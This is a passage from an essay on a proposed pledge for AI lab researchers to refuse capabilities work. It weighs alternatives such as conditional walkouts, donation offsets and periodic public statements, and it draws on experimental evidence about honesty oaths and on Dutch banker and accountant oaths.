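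How much harm the ban does depends partly on how many people sign. If five of a lab's 100 safety researchers refuse to work on behaviour rules, the other 95 can write them, and the five will probably find something else worth doing. If all 100 refuse, the lab will give the job to people who worry less about safety. Gao's five years are evidence only about the first situation.

A commenter pointed out that the check on each project gives signers another reason to persuade themselves that their work is good, because admitting otherwise would mean dropping the project or breaking a promise. The commenter thought this problem was probably smaller than the pledge's benefits. Signers could reduce it by demanding a margin, for example by accepting only projects whose expected benefit is at least twice the expected harm. The project in the earlier example, with 20 units of possible benefit and 5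 of possible harm, would then need a 33 per cent chance of success instead of 20 per cent. A signer who honestly put the chance at 10 per cent would have to inflate that estimate by 23 percentage points, instead of 10, to justify the project.

Another commenter thought the pledge had the wrong goal, since refusing capabilities work is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing a lot of good. Under their version, signers would take a project only if it came close to the most good they could do, after subtracting any harm from faster capabilities. This would exclude a harmless but nearly useless safety project, which Gao's pledge allows. But it would permit capabilities work that the signer expected to do enough good. One reply was that people naturally overestimate the good they do and underestimate how much they speed up AI, so they need a rule biased in the opposite direction.

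Comparing more projects makes that bias worse, even for an honest researcher. Suppose a researcher has ten possible projects, all worth nothing, and each estimate is wrong by up to 5 units in either direction. The best-looking project will appear to be worth about 4 units on average, because it is the one with the most favourable error. Under Gao's rules, a researcher can still look for the best project, but only after ruling out capabilities work.

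### Pledges to stay out or walk out together

One sceptic doubted that people would keep the pledge, because the signers of the 2018 weapons pledge seemed to have taken theirs lightly. Nobody was responsible for enforcing that earlier pledge, and Gao's proposal leaves out who would keep the list of signers and what would happen to someone who broke the new one.

Gao's pledge is meant for people who already work at a frontier lab. Someone else proposed that people worried about AI should pledge never to seek work at one. This promise would be much easier to check than Gao's, and it would keep people away from a lab's incentives. If many people took it, they would also show their peers how worried they were. 80,000 Hours disagreed that people should stay out, saying in a reply to *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* that a lab job can be the best step for some of its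 readers, even outside safety.

A third kind of promise takes effect only if enough people make it. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests asking lab staff whether they would sign a public pledge to stop working on capabilities for a set number of months if a minimum number of people at every frontier lab signed too. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety projects. The Anthropic employee who wants a worldwide halt might sign, since they said quitting would make sense if large numbers of people at other labs felt the same way.

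A conditional pledge takes effect only when every lab has reached the minimum, so nobody who signs it has to act alone. But if there are six labs and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of reaching the minimum, the chance that all six do is only about 26 per cent. Gao's pledge applies as soon as one researcher signs it, though that researcher can't stop the work.

### Donating to make up for the harm

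Another suggestion was that staff could do capabilities work and donate enough to safety causes to offset the harm, as some people do for their carbon emissions. Estimates of the right amount differed widely. One person guessed about 100 per cent of salary on average, reasoning that a unit of safety does perhaps 20 times as much good as a unit of capabilities does harm, but is hard to buy with money. Someone else estimated that the world spends 1,000 times as much on capabilities as on safety, and that a 10 per cent pledge by all staff could bring the ratio down to 10 to 1. That would be right only if salaries were the only cost of capabilities work. If a lab spends $80 on computing for every $20 it pays its staff, the pledge raises $2 for every $100 the lab spends, a ratio of 50 to 1.

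Several people objected to the idea of offsetting harm with donations. They argued that no donation could make up for some harms, such as helping to cause human extinction. Safety researchers at labs who donate to similar research are also relying on the same strategy twice. If their own work turns out to have sped up the race, their donations may have done so too. A real offset would fund people trying to limit that particular harm, such as campaigners for a pause.

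Offsetting also doesn't protect a researcher's judgement. One commenter suggested that a pledge might stop standards from slipping, show other people that the signer is trustworthy, or make pressure inside the company easier to resist. A researcher who accepts the manager's project and then donates money to offset it achieves none of these, and may find the next such project easier to accept.

A harsher proposal might reduce the pressure. Staff would commit to "burn" nearly all their earnings above about $100,000 a year by giving them to a random, ineffective charity. The charity has to be ineffective because people who donate to causes they value still have a reason to keep earning and do what the company asks. If Ana, the engineer in the earlier example, had to burn her $900,000 of unvested shares anyway, dismissal would cost her at most $100,000 of pay. With a 10 per cent chance of dismissal,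 the expected cost of refusing an assignment would fall from $100,000 to $10,000, and she would refuse.

The obvious drawback is that $900,000 would do almost no good. Ana could also change her mind once the shares vested, unless the commitment was irrevocable. One Anthropic employee, who has pledged half of their shares to charity, thought fairly seriously about committing all of them in that way. The main attraction was that outsiders would know of at least one employee who could not be biased by their shares. The employee doubted it would change their own decisions much. They may be right, but the advisers in the company-sale experiments also underestimated their own bias. Burning money, like having savings, would probably make bad projects easier to refuse but not much easier to recognise.

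### A statement every six months

lovkush, the blogger who discussed red lines with an Anthropic researcher, had a cheaper idea. Every six months, lab employees would publish a sentence saying that they had reflected on the risks and benefits of working there and had decided to stay or leave. lovkush accepted that people could copy and paste this sentence as easily as a list of red lines, but thought most would be unwilling to post it without having done the reflection. Someone can honestly publish a red line and change their mind later, whereas the statement is about something they have just done.

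Regularly posting a decision to stay would be a useful reminder to think about the question, but outsiders would learn little from it. If 100 employees posted that they had decided to stay, readers couldn't tell how long each had thought about it or whether anyone's reasons had changed since the last post. Adding a sentence on the strongest reason for leaving would help, because readers could compare it with the previous one.

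Employees may also hold back in public. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind argues that big companies generally let staff give interviews only if they trust them not to cause embarrassing headlines, and that listeners should assume these people are not fully speaking their minds. The researcher also thought companies mind a blunt social media post much less than an unauthorised interview, so a short written statement may be fairly safe. lovkush thinks staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are obliged to publish something of this kind, since they have already told the public they are worried.

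### Experiments on oaths

Research on honesty gives some idea of whether a promise changes what people do. Earlier studies produced mixed results, and cases of fraud and failed replications cast doubt on the field. The largest test, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), gave 21,506 people in Britain and the United States the chance to cheat on a small tax. Participants sorted numbers into odd and even and earned a penny for every second they had left, or 49 pence on average. They then reported their own earnings and paid 35 per cent of that figure to the Red Cross. Someone who earned 49 pence and reported nothing gained about 17 pence and faced no penalty.

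The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of 21 oaths or to no oath. Among the 953 people without an oath, 31.3 per cent under-reported their income, and the Red Cross lost 21.9 per cent of the tax they owed. On average, people reported 82.3 per cent of their income without an oath and 86.2 per cent with one. Ten of the oaths had statistically significant effects of 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

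Participants who took the most effective oath promised to be honest "when reporting my final income from the sorting task". Only 18.5 per cent of them cheated, and the lost tax fell to 11.6 per cent. The best of 21 results is usually partly due to luck, and correcting for this reduced the estimated effect from 8.5 to 7.4 points. An oath stating that misreporting was forbidden was nearly as effective. Swearing on one's honour, declaring oneself an honest person, or promising to earn fellow citizens' trust had no significant effect.

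It is less certain that specific wording beats a plain promise to "provide honest information in this study". The plain promise did not do significantly better than no oath, but after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons, none of the other oaths did significantly better than the plain one. People were slightly more honest when they took the oath just before reporting their income instead of before the sorting task. Retyping an oath was generally no better than ticking a box, but the most effective oath raised honesty by 12.6 points when people typed it out and 5.0 when they ticked a box.

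Shaul Shalvi, a behavioural economist who wrote a commentary on the study, concluded that "subtle hints are not sufficient", according to Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior—If the Wording Is Right*. He also wants researchers to test the oaths outside the laboratory before anyone relies on them.

In most smaller experiments, oaths also helped a little. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, offering future managers a truth-telling oath reduced dishonest messages in a game from 56 to 41 per cent, though a fall that large would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time if the oath had no effect. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a small benefit across a series of studies, but in one of them the oath made people less honest. Commitment to another individual made no difference, so signers of Gao's pledge can't rely on loyalty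 to their outside contacts to make them keep it. They will get more from asking those contacts hard questions about a project.

Publishing a list of signers may not reassure the public much either. Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2025), in *Why do oaths work?*, found that people keep oaths partly to protect their self-image and partly because of how the other players see them. But a signature alone was not enough to earn the other players' trust, which depended on experience instead. Outsiders will probably trust Gao's signers only after seeing some of them turn down projects.

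All these experiments tested whether people do what they know to be honest. A participant who earned 49 pence knew what to report, whereas a safety researcher often doesn't know whether a project does more good than harm. The results therefore give some support to the promises to avoid capabilities work and resist promotion, when the researcher can see that the promise applies, but almost none to the check on each project. Nobody knows whether an oath that works against a temptation of 17 pence would also work against one of several million dollars.

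### Dutch bankers and accountants

Bank staff in the Netherlands face a conflict more like a lab employee's, because their employer profits when they give bad advice. Since 2015 they have all had to swear, among other things, to put the customer's interests at the centre of their decisions. For *The Banker’s Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) sent trained auditors posing as customers to 201 branches of two large banks. Each auditor asked about borrowing €8,000 for a car and mentioned having €12,000 in savings. A Dutch budgeting institute advised someone in that position to keep €3,800 in reserve, which left enough to buy the car without a loan.

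Even so, 46.3 per cent of the advisers recommended the loan more strongly than the savings. Only 29.9 per cent did when the customer began by asking what the banker's oath was for. When the customer instead asked how the bank protected its clients' interests, 35.8 per cent did, which was not significantly different from the result when the customer asked nothing.

Every adviser had taken the oath, so the study can't show how many would have pushed the loan without it. Nearly half pushed it despite having sworn, and one question about the oath reduced that number by about a third. The question may have worked partly because it made the customer seem well informed. Either way, a researcher who signs Gao's pledge and never revisits it may get little from it. Having a friend ask about the pledge when a new project comes up could make a real difference.

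A study of Dutch accountants provides more encouraging evidence for a promise that people make only once. In 2016 a new law required holders of a professional accounting degree to take an integrity oath, which added no rules or penalties. Researchers compared how financial reports changed at companies whose finance chief had this degree and at companies whose finance chief didn't. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Can Integrity Pledges Improve Financial Reporting?* (2023) reports that companies whose finance chief had to swear used less aggressive accounting and were less likely to cut spending on things like maintenance or advertising just to reach an earnings target. Such cuts are normally legal, as most capabilities work is, so the oath seems to have influenced decisions that the law left open. The study covers only the first three years, so the effect may since have faded.

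Unlike the accountants' compulsory oath, Gao's pledge would be voluntary, so the people most willing to sign it are probably those who already avoid capabilities work. If signers later turned down more capabilities projects than their colleagues, the difference might have existed before anybody signed. A lab or an outside group could test the pledge fairly by finding 200 safety researchers willing to sign, asking a random half to wait a year, and comparing which projects the two halves accepted.

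### A more specific wording

Gao's pledge names a kind of work, which is better than a promise to be responsible. But people can disagree about what counts as "capabilities" work, and the promise to resist incentives resembles the oaths about honour and character that did poorly in the tax game. The experiments suggest tying each promise to an action that both the signer and an outsider would recognise.

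| Gao's promise | A more specific version |
|---|---|
| Not to work on capabilities | I will not join a project whose main measure of success is a model's performance or sales |
| To take only projects that do more good than harm | Before accepting a project, I will write down its likely benefits and harms and show them to a named person outside the lab |
| To resist promotion and esteem | I will decline a forbidden project even if my manager tells me that my promotion depends on it |
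| To keep in touch with outside critics | Every three months I will discuss my current work with that person |

Signers could write these sentences out again each time a manager offered them a project, since the tax oath worked best when people typed it, and slightly better when they took it just before they had to act. They would also need to agree with their employer beforehand on what they may tell outsiders. OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute involving their contact with outside organisations.

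The new first line leads to the same answers as Gao's on two of the three projects. A team improving RLHF measures its success by how much people prefer the model's answers, so a signer could not join it. The study of how RLHF goes wrong succeeds if it correctly predicts when the true score will start to fall, so a signer could work on that. It is still unclear whether a signer could work on the behaviour rules, because a lab might judge them by how reliably the model obeys them, which is not clearly a measure of either performance or safety. Gao could settle this by naming the Model Spec in the pledge, as the most effective oath in the tax game named the sorting task.
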